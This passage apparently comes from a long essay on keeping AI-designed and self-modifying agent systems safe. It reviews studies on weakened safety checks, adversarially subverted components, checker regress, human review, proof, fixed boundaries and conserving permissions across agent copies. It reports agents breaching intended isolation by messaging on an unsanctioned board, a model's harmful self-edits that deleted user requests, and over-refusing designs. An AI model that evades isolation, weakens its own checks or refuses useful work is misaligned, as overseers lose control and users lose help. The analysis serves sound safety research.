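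SafeEvolve has the lowest rate of harm, but each figure covers only 150 tasks, so 4.0%, 4.7% and 5.3% correspond to six, seven and eight tasks. SecureClaw's fixed rules did about as well on harm and left the agent more useful. Surprisingly, the version that judged only usefulness cut harm by more than half, so much of the benefit may come from keeping the library tidy. SafeEvolve's main advantage is that it keeps unsafe skills from being retrieved, which could matter more over longer use than over the three tasks tested.

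### Checks that a redesign makes cheaper

A safety check adds to the cost of every run and seldom changes an answer. If the benchmark contains no case that needs the check, a search that counts cost will favour designs without it. The check would also count as useless under the removal test used to find useless components, because removing it would not change the results. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, point out that the optimiser can change any safety mechanism built into the architecture. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) recommends keeping safeguards outside the harness for this reason.

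A designer can also weaken a check without deleting it. Suppose it reduces the work in the iron review by saving each bias verdict and repeating the check only when the paper's text changes. This works until a journal retracts a paper in a separate notice. The paper's text is unchanged, so the review keeps using the old verdict.

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of failure in programs that check permission before they act. (This is not the team behind the Darwin Gödel Machine.) Language models repeatedly edited the programs to make them more efficient or clearer. One edit saved the result of a permission check and repeated the check only when a version number changed. The edited program passed every test. The researchers then added a rule that let permission also depend on a grant held elsewhere. Someone could withdraw that grant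 without changing the version number, and the edited program would keep acting without permission. The original program remained correct because it checked every time.

In this experiment, three models each produced 24 edit histories. All the resulting programs had passed full testing under the old rule. Under the new rule, 22 of the 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol were unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to miss work they were allowed to do, while Qwen3 Coder's stayed correct.

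New tests exposed the unsafe programs, but that didn't always stop them from running. What happened next depended on which programs the loop tested again:

| What the loop retests under the new rule | Unsafe programs in use, of 72 | Unsafe on independently composed tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22 | 23 |
| The program it will edit next | 22 | 23 |
| The program it will run | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

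Zhang and colleagues found the same persistence with selection code from existing systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine. With old scores in the archive, the code still selected an unsafe program after 100 rounds in 22 of 48 histories, although each of those archives contained a correct program. In a matched comparison with refreshed scores, none of the 48 histories was unsafe on the original tests, and three were unsafe on the independent tests.

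An unsafe program can also survive if the design loop keeps the current program whenever every proposed replacement fails, even when the current program has failed too. Zhang and colleagues recommend falling back to an earlier program that passes the current tests, or pausing if there isn't one.

Repairs also work better when they start from the original program. Six rounds of editing the failed code left 14 of 42 failed programs unsafe, while editing the original program left one. The gap was largest for Qwen3 Coder, and stronger models repaired most of the failures from either starting point.

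In the study's main comparison, two approaches ended with programs that were fully correct and still cost over 43% less to run than the originals. One approach tested every program fully from the start, and the other restored an earlier program when necessary. The 43% figure excludes the cost of testing, which could exceed the saving for a system that few people use.

These tasks suit the method unusually well because each starts with a correct program and a written rule for what is permitted. Nobody has a comparable rule for what is safe to tell a particular patient in the iron review.

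### Putting safety in the score

Most of the searches described so far scored designs on performance, and sometimes on cost. *AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster 2025, NeurIPS) also scored them on safety. Claude 3.5 Sonnet designed the architectures, which ran on GPT-4o mini. The search started from the same seven hand-made designs as Hu and colleagues' search and produced ten new designs in each of 20 rounds. It grouped similar designs and kept each one as a parent unless another in its group beat it on one score and at least matched it on the other.

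The capability score in each run came from one of three benchmarks: DROP (reading comprehension), MMLU (school and professional subjects) or GPQA (graduate-level science). The safety score came from SaladData, a set of prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. A language model judged each response against a list of principles. Rosser and Foerster also measured how helpful the designs were on TruthfulQA, a set of ordinary questions. The hand-made designs scored 85 to 87 for helpfulness.

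| Benchmark in the run | Capability, best hand-made design | Capability, chosen design | Safety, safest hand-made design | Safety, chosen design | Helpfulness, chosen design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 78.0 | 62.0 | 40.8 | 86.0 | 83.6 |
| MMLU | 81.6 | 84.0 | 40.8 | 84.4 | 76.0 |
| GPQA | 32.4 | 36.8 | 40.8 | 49.2 | 86.8 |

The main result is an average relative gain in safety of 79.4%, which matches the average of the three chosen designs' gains over the safest hand-made design (111%, 107% and 21%). The average safety score rose from 40.8 to 73.2 points, so the chosen designs still failed on about a quarter of the prompts on average, and the one from the GPQA run failed on half.

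Rosser and Foerster report that capability stayed the same or improved, but in the DROP run the chosen design did worse than six of the seven hand-made ones. In the GPQA run, one design scored 95.2 on safety but only 49.6 on helpfulness, because a system can avoid harmful answers by refusing to answer. Rosser and Foerster excluded designs of this kind, which left a gain of eight points in that run.

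They also reversed the safety score for ten rounds, so that designs scored higher for unsafe answers as well as for capability. The designer had no instruction to look for unsafe designs. The least safe design that emerged gave unsafe answers to 81.6% of the prompts. Its capability was within the range of the hand-made designs, so a developer who looked only at capability would have had no warning that it was unsafe.

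Rosser and Foerster conclude from this that unsafe designs are easier to find than safe ones, but the evidence is weak. The least safe hand-made design already gave unsafe answers to 76.8% of the prompts, and the margins of error overlap. The most capable design from the same reversed search gave unsafe answers to 26.0%, fewer than any hand-made design did.

When they scored capability alone, safety hardly changed. AFlow's search, which also ignored safety, had made its system much less safe. The models and tasks differed and there were only a few searches, so neither result can be generalized to all automated design. My best guess is that the effect on safety depends on which structure a search happens to find, since an ensemble that selects other answers over refusals reduces safety in a way that many other improvements don't.

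### Designing against an adversary

Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026), in *MaMa*, start from the assumption that some component will fail, and score the whole system with that component working against it. They treat design as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a choice and the other then responds. In simplified notation, the designer looks for the architecture *a* with the largest value of

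$$Q(a) + \eta \min_{a' \in N_\epsilon(a)} S(a')$$

Here *Q* measures the quality of the system's work in normal use, and *S* measures its safety. The set $N_\epsilon(a)$ contains every version of the system in which an adversary has replaced up to *ε* components, and *η* is the weight given to safety. A design therefore gets credit only for the safety it keeps in the worst of these versions.

GPT-5.1 proposes a design, and a second model makes 25 attempts to subvert it, usually by taking over one component. GPT-5.1 then receives the five most damaging attempts and revises the design. A judge model rates safety from 1 to 5. The starting systems already have common protections, such as giving each component only the tools it needs.

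| Environment | Starting system, normal use | Starting system, one component subverted | *MaMa*'s design, one component subverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 4.89 | 1.66 | 3.81 |
| Personal assistant | 4.31 | 1.53 | 3.75 |
| Financial articles | 4.29 | 2.46 | 4.26 |
| Writing code | 4.65 | 3.20 | 4.63 |

The designs often require one component to request each action, another to draft it and a third to approve it. In the iron review, this would prevent a faulty component from sending out advice on its own. But it wouldn't help the man with haemochromatosis unless the approving component could see his original message.

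Quality stayed about the same in travel planning and rose in the other three environments. When Nöther and colleagues designed against three subverted components instead of one, quality fell in all four environments, most sharply for the personal assistant, from 3.4 to 1.5. Safety ratings rose in two environments and fell in two, so preparing for a stronger adversary lowered quality a lot without reliably improving safety. Designs made to withstand one subverted component mostly remained safe with as many as three, but safety often dropped steeply beyond that.

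*MaMa* comes with no proven guarantee. The formula is defined by the worst possible subversion, but the method uses the worst of 25 attempts by one model. Nöther and colleagues found that more attempts rarely uncovered anything worse, and that the designs also held up against a different model as the adversary. This is decent evidence that the designs can resist adversaries of about that strength, but a much more capable one could still find a subversion that both models missed.

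The game also assumes that an adversary can't change which components can communicate, an assumption that somebody has to check in a real system. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, meant to be isolated from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned board. AI did not design this architecture, but any architecture that relies on isolation could fail in the same way. A diagram with no line between two components shows only what its designer intended. One simple test is to put a unique phrase into one component's input and search for it in the records of every component that should never receive it.

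### What a safety score leaves out

Scoring designs on safety helps. AgentBreeder's large gains appeared only when safety was in the objective, and *MaMa*'s designs were much safer under attack than ones the same method optimised for quality alone. But the score isn't enough, partly because both methods choose a final design by adding safety to capability or quality, so a design that is five points less safe can win by being six points more capable. To avoid that trade, a developer can set a minimum for safety instead, as Robeyns and colleagues suggest.

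A safety minimum is only as good as the tests behind it. AgentBreeder used a second benchmark to catch designs that refused too much, but its tests wouldn't catch a review that lost track of a patient's illness between its first and second components. The question about iron and tiredness is harmless, and the answer is harmful only because the person who asked has that illness. To find that fault, someone has to anticipate it and write a test that runs through the whole system.

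Rare harms are hard to rule out even with well-chosen tests. If a system causes harm in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. AgentBreeder tested each chosen design on 250 prompts. A perfect score would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with harm in about 1.2% of cases. For a health app whose ten million users each ask one question, that could mean harm to 120,000 people. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, the developers would need about 30,000 tests without a failure, and they would have to repeat them after the next redesign.

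## Who checks the designer

Someone also has to choose those 30,000 tests and decide whether the redesigned system has passed. If an AI does that, someone has to decide whether to trust the AI.

Suppose a designer changes the bias check in the iron review, and another AI, the checker, approves the change. The checker has its own instructions and components, which an AI may have designed, perhaps by searching for the version that best matched past approvals. A third AI could check the checker, but then somebody would have to approve that AI too.

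*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the same regress for improvement. A fixed designer limits how far a system can improve, and adding a designer of designers only moves the limit up a level. The paper avoids this by letting the designer edit itself. That doesn't work for approval, because a designer that approves its own changes adds no check.

Extra checkers can still help if they make different mistakes. In the harness audit, GPT-5.6 Luna missed about a quarter of the planted tampering. If three checkers each miss a quarter of bad designs, and their misses are independent, all three will miss only about 1.6% of them. But suppose a share *c* of bad designs fools every checker, and each checker independently misses a share *m* of the rest. Then *k* checkers together miss

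$$c + (1-c)\,m^k$$

If all the checkers miss the same 10% of problems, adding more checkers like them can't bring the share missed below 10%. Checkers probably miss many of the same problems if they run on the same model, or if a search selected them for agreeing with the same past approvals.

A checker can also get worse over time. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluator drift" for changes in the criteria that decide which updates a system keeps. Even a checker that never changes can favour the wrong designs, since language models acting as judges are known to have biases about the style and order of answers. If developers revise a checker using designs it has already approved, its blind spots may grow with each round.

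So the chain of checks has to end with something other than another AI's judgement. That could be human reviewers, a proof, a boundary the designer can't edit, or a limit on which designs the designer may propose.

### People as the last reviewers

There is some evidence that human review of ordinary code can absorb a large increase in output. He and colleagues (July 2026) followed 802 developers whose output of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) rose to 2.09 times its baseline. Teams merged and later reverted about the same share of these changes as before, so roughly twice as much work got through without an obvious fall in quality. If the reviewers' total hours didn't increase, each change got about half as much attention.

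This is only indirect evidence about architectures. A merge means somebody accepted a change, which they can do without understanding it, and a revert requires somebody to notice a fault. The drifting question in the iron review might not show up in either measure for a long time, because every component follows its instructions. A pull request is also usually one change to a system its reviewers already know, whereas a planner can deliver a whole architecture that nobody has seen. A more direct test would repeat Wang and colleagues' planted-fault experiment with people reading AI-written workflows.

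*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* gives a better idea of how much reviewers would have to read. A model solves a batch of 60 tasks, reads the full records of those runs, and edits the harness it runs on. The harness starts as a single 49-line file. The limit on new lines falls from 500 in the first round to 100 in the fifth, so a harness can gain at most 1,500 lines. The four models tested ended with harnesses of 221 to 1,086 lines, which a programmer could read in a day.

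But reading the code might not have exposed the worst mistake. In the first round, GPT-5.6 Luna added code that deleted old messages when a conversation got too long. The code protected only the system prompt and the task description. In tasks that involve talking to a user, the user's requests arrive later in the conversation, so the harness deleted those too. The agent then repeatedly inspected its surroundings until it ran out of time.

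Luna wrongly treated the longer runs as useless repetition. Over the next three rounds, it cut the harness's stored history from 480,000 characters to 48,000. By the end, 31% of runs timed out, up from 6%, and the average score was 9.23 points below that of the 49-line harness.

A reviewer who saw only these edits would have seen one number getting smaller for a plausible reason. To learn that the reason was wrong, they would have had to read the run records, with 60 new ones every round from five kinds of work. This counts against the view that readable code is enough, because the code was easy to read but didn't reveal the mistake. It fits Ought's view better, since someone who checked Luna's reasoning against the records before each change could have stopped the damage early, though that takes much more time.

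If a proper review of one redesign takes two hours, a designer that delivers one redesign a week is easy to supervise, but one that delivers 20 a day would need five full-time reviewers. Zhang and colleagues warn that self-modifying systems may change far faster than people can audit or interpret them. They published the logs of their own experiments, including every prompt, tool call and code change, which helps others audit the work but still requires someone to read the logs.

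Human review can therefore end the regress only if no design goes into use until the reviewers have finished with it. Claude Code's auto mode doesn't meet this condition, because it asks for approval only at the first launch. On the pessimistic view, most developers will also let designs go into use without waiting for review.

### Proof and its substitutes

A proof would allow a designer to work at its own pace. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which he proposed in 2003, is a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. It starts with a formal description of its own code, its hardware, its goal and what it knows about its surroundings. One part of the program searches for proofs. In simplified notation, it has to prove that

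$$\mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{rewrite now}] > \mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{keep the current code and go on searching}]$$

where *u* is the total reward it will collect in the future. The right-hand side includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so a change that merely helps a little may not qualify.

This would end the regress because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who finds it. A short, fixed program can check each step, even if the designer that produced the proof is completely opaque. People would have to trust only that program and the assumptions the proof starts from.

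The assumptions are the difficulty. To prove that a new bias check improves the iron review, the machine would need a formal definition of good advice about iron, and a formal account of how a language model responds to every paper it might read. Nobody has either. Zhang and colleagues call the approach impractical in real-world settings. (Jenny Zhang also led the work on the Darwin Gödel Machine, which borrows Schmidhuber's name but relies on benchmark scores instead of proofs.)

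Testing gives a much weaker guarantee than a proof, which covers every case that its assumptions allow. Tests cover only the cases that somebody chose, so someone else has to check those choices, and that checker needs checking too.

The word "verified" can hide this difference. Xu and Tai (2026), in *Meta-Agent*, describe a system that turns a task description into what they call a verified multi-agent system. It works like this:

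1. A planner divides the task among a few agents. For each agent, it specifies the inputs and outputs and writes criteria for checking them.
2. After a web search for useful material, a model writes the code and instructions for each agent.
3. A static check confirms that the code is well formed, has the required interface and starts without an error.
4. A verifier, which is another language model, simulates the agent on sample inputs and judges whether it would meet the criteria.
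5. If the agent fails, the verifier names the type of fault. Depending on the type, the system rewrites the code, repeats the search or changes the plan. Each agent gets up to three verification passes.

Once the system is running, a verifier also checks each agent's output before the next agent receives it.

These checks find real faults. In a worked example where four agents complete Python functions, the verifier rejected the first version of the agent that reads the specification, because that agent passed on raw text instead of the required fields and never used the search tool it had listed. Removing verification lowered the full system's score on a reading comprehension benchmark from 82.7 to 75.6, a larger drop than from removing the planning, the web search or the initial analysis of the request. Xu and Tai ran each configuration only once, so the exact differences are uncertain,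 but a seven-point drop is probably not just noise.

These checks are not proofs, because a language model predicts what an agent would do and compares the prediction with criteria that a language model also wrote. When Xu and Tai ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.6, that model filled every role, including the verifier's, so the designer and the verifier could easily have missed the same problems.

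The verifier also interprets the criteria more loosely than a program would. In the same worked example, the contract for the code-writing agent calls for a guard clause for every edge case in the plan. The verifier passed a function that had no separate guard for an empty list, because the loop gave the right answer anyway. This was sensible, but "verified" here means only that the verifier judged the work acceptable, and the same leniency could let a faulty design pass.

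The criteria may also leave something out, such as the need to pass on the fact that the man has haemochromatosis. Xu and Tai's approach resembles Ought's in judging each component by its role before anyone knows the final score. Their work supports the idea that such checks are useful, but the planner still defines the roles, and only another model checks the planner.

### A boundary the designer can't edit

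HyperAgents, the method in *Hyperagents*, puts the agent that solves tasks and the designer that modifies it into one program, and lets the designer edit the whole program, including itself. The designer's entire initial instruction is to modify any part of the code.

Zhang and colleagues ran this for 100 rounds on two jobs at once, predicting whether conferences had accepted a research paper and writing reward functions for training a simulated robot. On papers held back for testing, median accuracy rose from 0% to 71%, compared with 63% for a hand-made reviewer. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so the early gains came partly from learning the format. When the designer couldn't edit itself, the median stayed at 0%.

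The designers then had to build agents for a new job, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Each designer had 50 rounds and started from the same basic agent. The original designer's best agents still had a median score of 0%, while those built by the designers that had evolved on papers and robots reached 62%. Self-editing had made the evolved designers better at designing, at least for these tasks.

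The evolved designers also did some checking themselves. One added code to detect lopsided verdicts, which flagged an agent that accepted 99% of papers and was right only 49% of the time. After a correction, accuracy rose to 63%. But the designer could measure this improvement only because it had a score that it hadn't written.

That score was outside the designer's reach. The table compares this boundary with the one in the experiment where Luna damaged its own harness.

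| | HyperAgents | Self-editing harness |
|---|---|---|
| What the designer may edit | The task-solving agent and the designer itself | Every file of the harness, which also runs the designer |
| What stays fixed | The evaluator, the tasks, the model, the number of rounds and the rule for choosing parents | The model, the interface that runs commands and records everything, the checks on edits and the sandboxes |
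| How a new version survives | It has to run, and a higher score makes it likelier to become a parent | It has to pass the checks on edits, whatever its score |

A fixed boundary can end the regress because people need to check it only once, as long as it stays fixed. It is also the best protection if the pessimists are right about legibility, since it doesn't require anyone to understand the designs inside it.

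The boundary does little to show whether those designs are good, however. The self-editing harness has simple checks on edits. An edit may change only the harness, must change something besides the designer's notes, and must stay within the limit on new lines. The new version must also complete a trial run with a stand-in for the model. Luna's harmful edits passed all these checks, and so did a rule that GPT-5.6 Sol added in a later round. That rule made one category of tasks impossible to complete and lowered the score on that benchmark from 47 to 38. The boundary kept the records accurate and the agent contained, so the damage was easy to measure afterwards.

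The boundary around the fixed parts of a system may also move. Zhang and colleagues write that every system has such a boundary, but they see the fixed parts as limits on improvement and want later versions to change more of them, eventually including the evaluation. They have already tried this with the rule for choosing which designs become parents. Averaged over the two jobs, test scores reached 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 when the designer could rewrite the rule, and 0.532 with the hand-made rule. The differences weren't statistically significant, so keeping the rule fixed didn't measurably lower scores here. If a later designer writes a better rule, developers will have a reason to stop keeping it fixed.

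### Authority that doesn't grow with copying

Limits on one agent can fail when the agent makes new versions of itself. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may spend at most 100 units and run in one place at a time. The agent produces two new versions, and each passes every check on its own. If each inherits the original permissions, the pair can spend 200 units and run in two places at once.

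Permissions can also combine in ways nobody approved. One version of the iron review might keep permission to read patients' messages, while another keeps permission to email study authors. If the two work together, a patient's message could end up in an author's inbox.

Zhu and Wang propose that authority should be conserved. If *B* is the original budget, *s* the amount already spent and $b_i$ the amount set aside for each version *i* now running, then

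$$\sum_i b_i \le B - s$$

A ledger outside the agents keeps these accounts, and a broker, also outside them, checks every protected action against the ledger before it happens. The same principle covers several other events:

| Event | What could go wrong | Zhu and Wang's rule |
|---|---|---|
| A new version replaces an old one | After a crash, both can act | The ledger retires one and activates the other in a single step |
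| One version splits into several | Each gets the full budget | They divide what is left |
| Someone revokes a permission | A copy that was offline keeps using it | The broker refuses every descendant that depends on it |
| Someone restores an old version | Its spent budget comes back | It counts as a new version and recovers nothing |
| A new version seeks approval | It controls all the approvers | Only approvers outside its control count |

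The last rule applies to the regress. Checkers with different names count as one if the same party controls them all, and as none if that party is the designer. Someone outside the system still has to decide which approvers are independent, and the ledger can't detect a mistake in that decision.

*AuthorityLens (2026)* draws a related distinction between adding an agent that can act alone and adding one whose approval the others need. An agent that can act alone replicates authority, which adds one more way for something to go wrong. A required reviewer separates authority, and adding one lowered the assistant's own measured authority in the configurations tested with Gemini models. A checker that can only comment on designs would therefore be a much weaker check than one that can block them.

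Proof is practical here, though not for a whole design. Zhu and Wang prove that their rules conserve authority, provided that every protected action passes through the broker, the ledger's records are authentic, and several other conditions hold. Their prototype gave the expected decision in all 32 test cases, including when they wrapped it around a modified tool from the Darwin Gödel Machine. But it doesn't verify callers' identities, so a real deployment would have to add authentication.

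The proof covers what agents are allowed to do, but Zhu and Wang explicitly leave out whether an evaluator's judgement is sound. In the iron review, the ledger could stop a new version from overspending or emailing strangers, but it couldn't detect that a permitted answer was bad for a man with haemochromatosis.

### A smaller space of designs

If a designer could use only approved components and approved connections, people could do most of their checking in advance. Suppose the iron review must be a chain of six steps, each chosen from ten approved components. There are a million such chains, too many to read, but only 100 possible connections from one component to the next, and a small team could review them all.

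This approach would miss some dangerous combinations but catch the cruder mismatches, and a person would have accepted the role of every part of a design. That makes it attractive on Ought's view.

Existing systems restrict only part of the design. Shah and Kathrotia divide a harness into four modules, for context, control, actions and verification. In the approach they favour, the designer edits each module separately, each edit must pass validation, and a final step merges the edits and resolves conflicts. On a set of real software problems, they report that this worked better than rewriting the whole harness or only revising prompts, at a fraction of the cost. Restriction evidently doesn't have to hurt performance, and it may help by keeping an edit to one module from breaking another. But this kind of restriction limits where the designer may make changes more than what it may write there.

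*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* argues that restrictions of this kind leave no room for mechanisms that nobody planned for. Its experiment gives that objection little support. The four models could change anything in the harness, yet they all added limits on long outputs, time limits for commands and a way to shorten the conversation, and three added a check before finishing. None added skills, memory or subagents, although their instructions had mentioned these as examples. All the common additions would fit into Shah and Kathrotia's four modules. However, five rounds starting from a 49-line harness may mostly reward basic repairs, so longer searches could make more use of the freedom.

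In HyperAgents, restricting the AI designers would have sharply limited their gains, since they barely improved the paper reviewer unless they could edit themselves. The loss seems to depend on what people put off limits. Confining edits to certain modules hardly reduced performance or even improved it, while preventing the designer from changing its own methods reduced performance a lot.

Xu and Tai's system restricts connections instead. Its planner may only produce a graph without loops, in which work always moves forward from one agent to the next. A plan for the iron review could not then include the rule that relaxes the question and searches again. That would remove the source of the drift from a healthy man to anaemic women, but it would also leave people with unusual questions without an answer. (The system can rerun agents after a failed check, which might recover some of this.)

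A designer limited to an approved list will eventually need a component that isn't on it, such as the check on who funded a study. Somebody has to decide whether to add it, which brings back the original problem on a smaller scale. People would have to review one new component and its 21 new connections (ten in each direction and one to itself), instead of a new architecture for every redesign. They could probably keep up with that, unless competitors with no list were visibly getting better results and approval became a formality.
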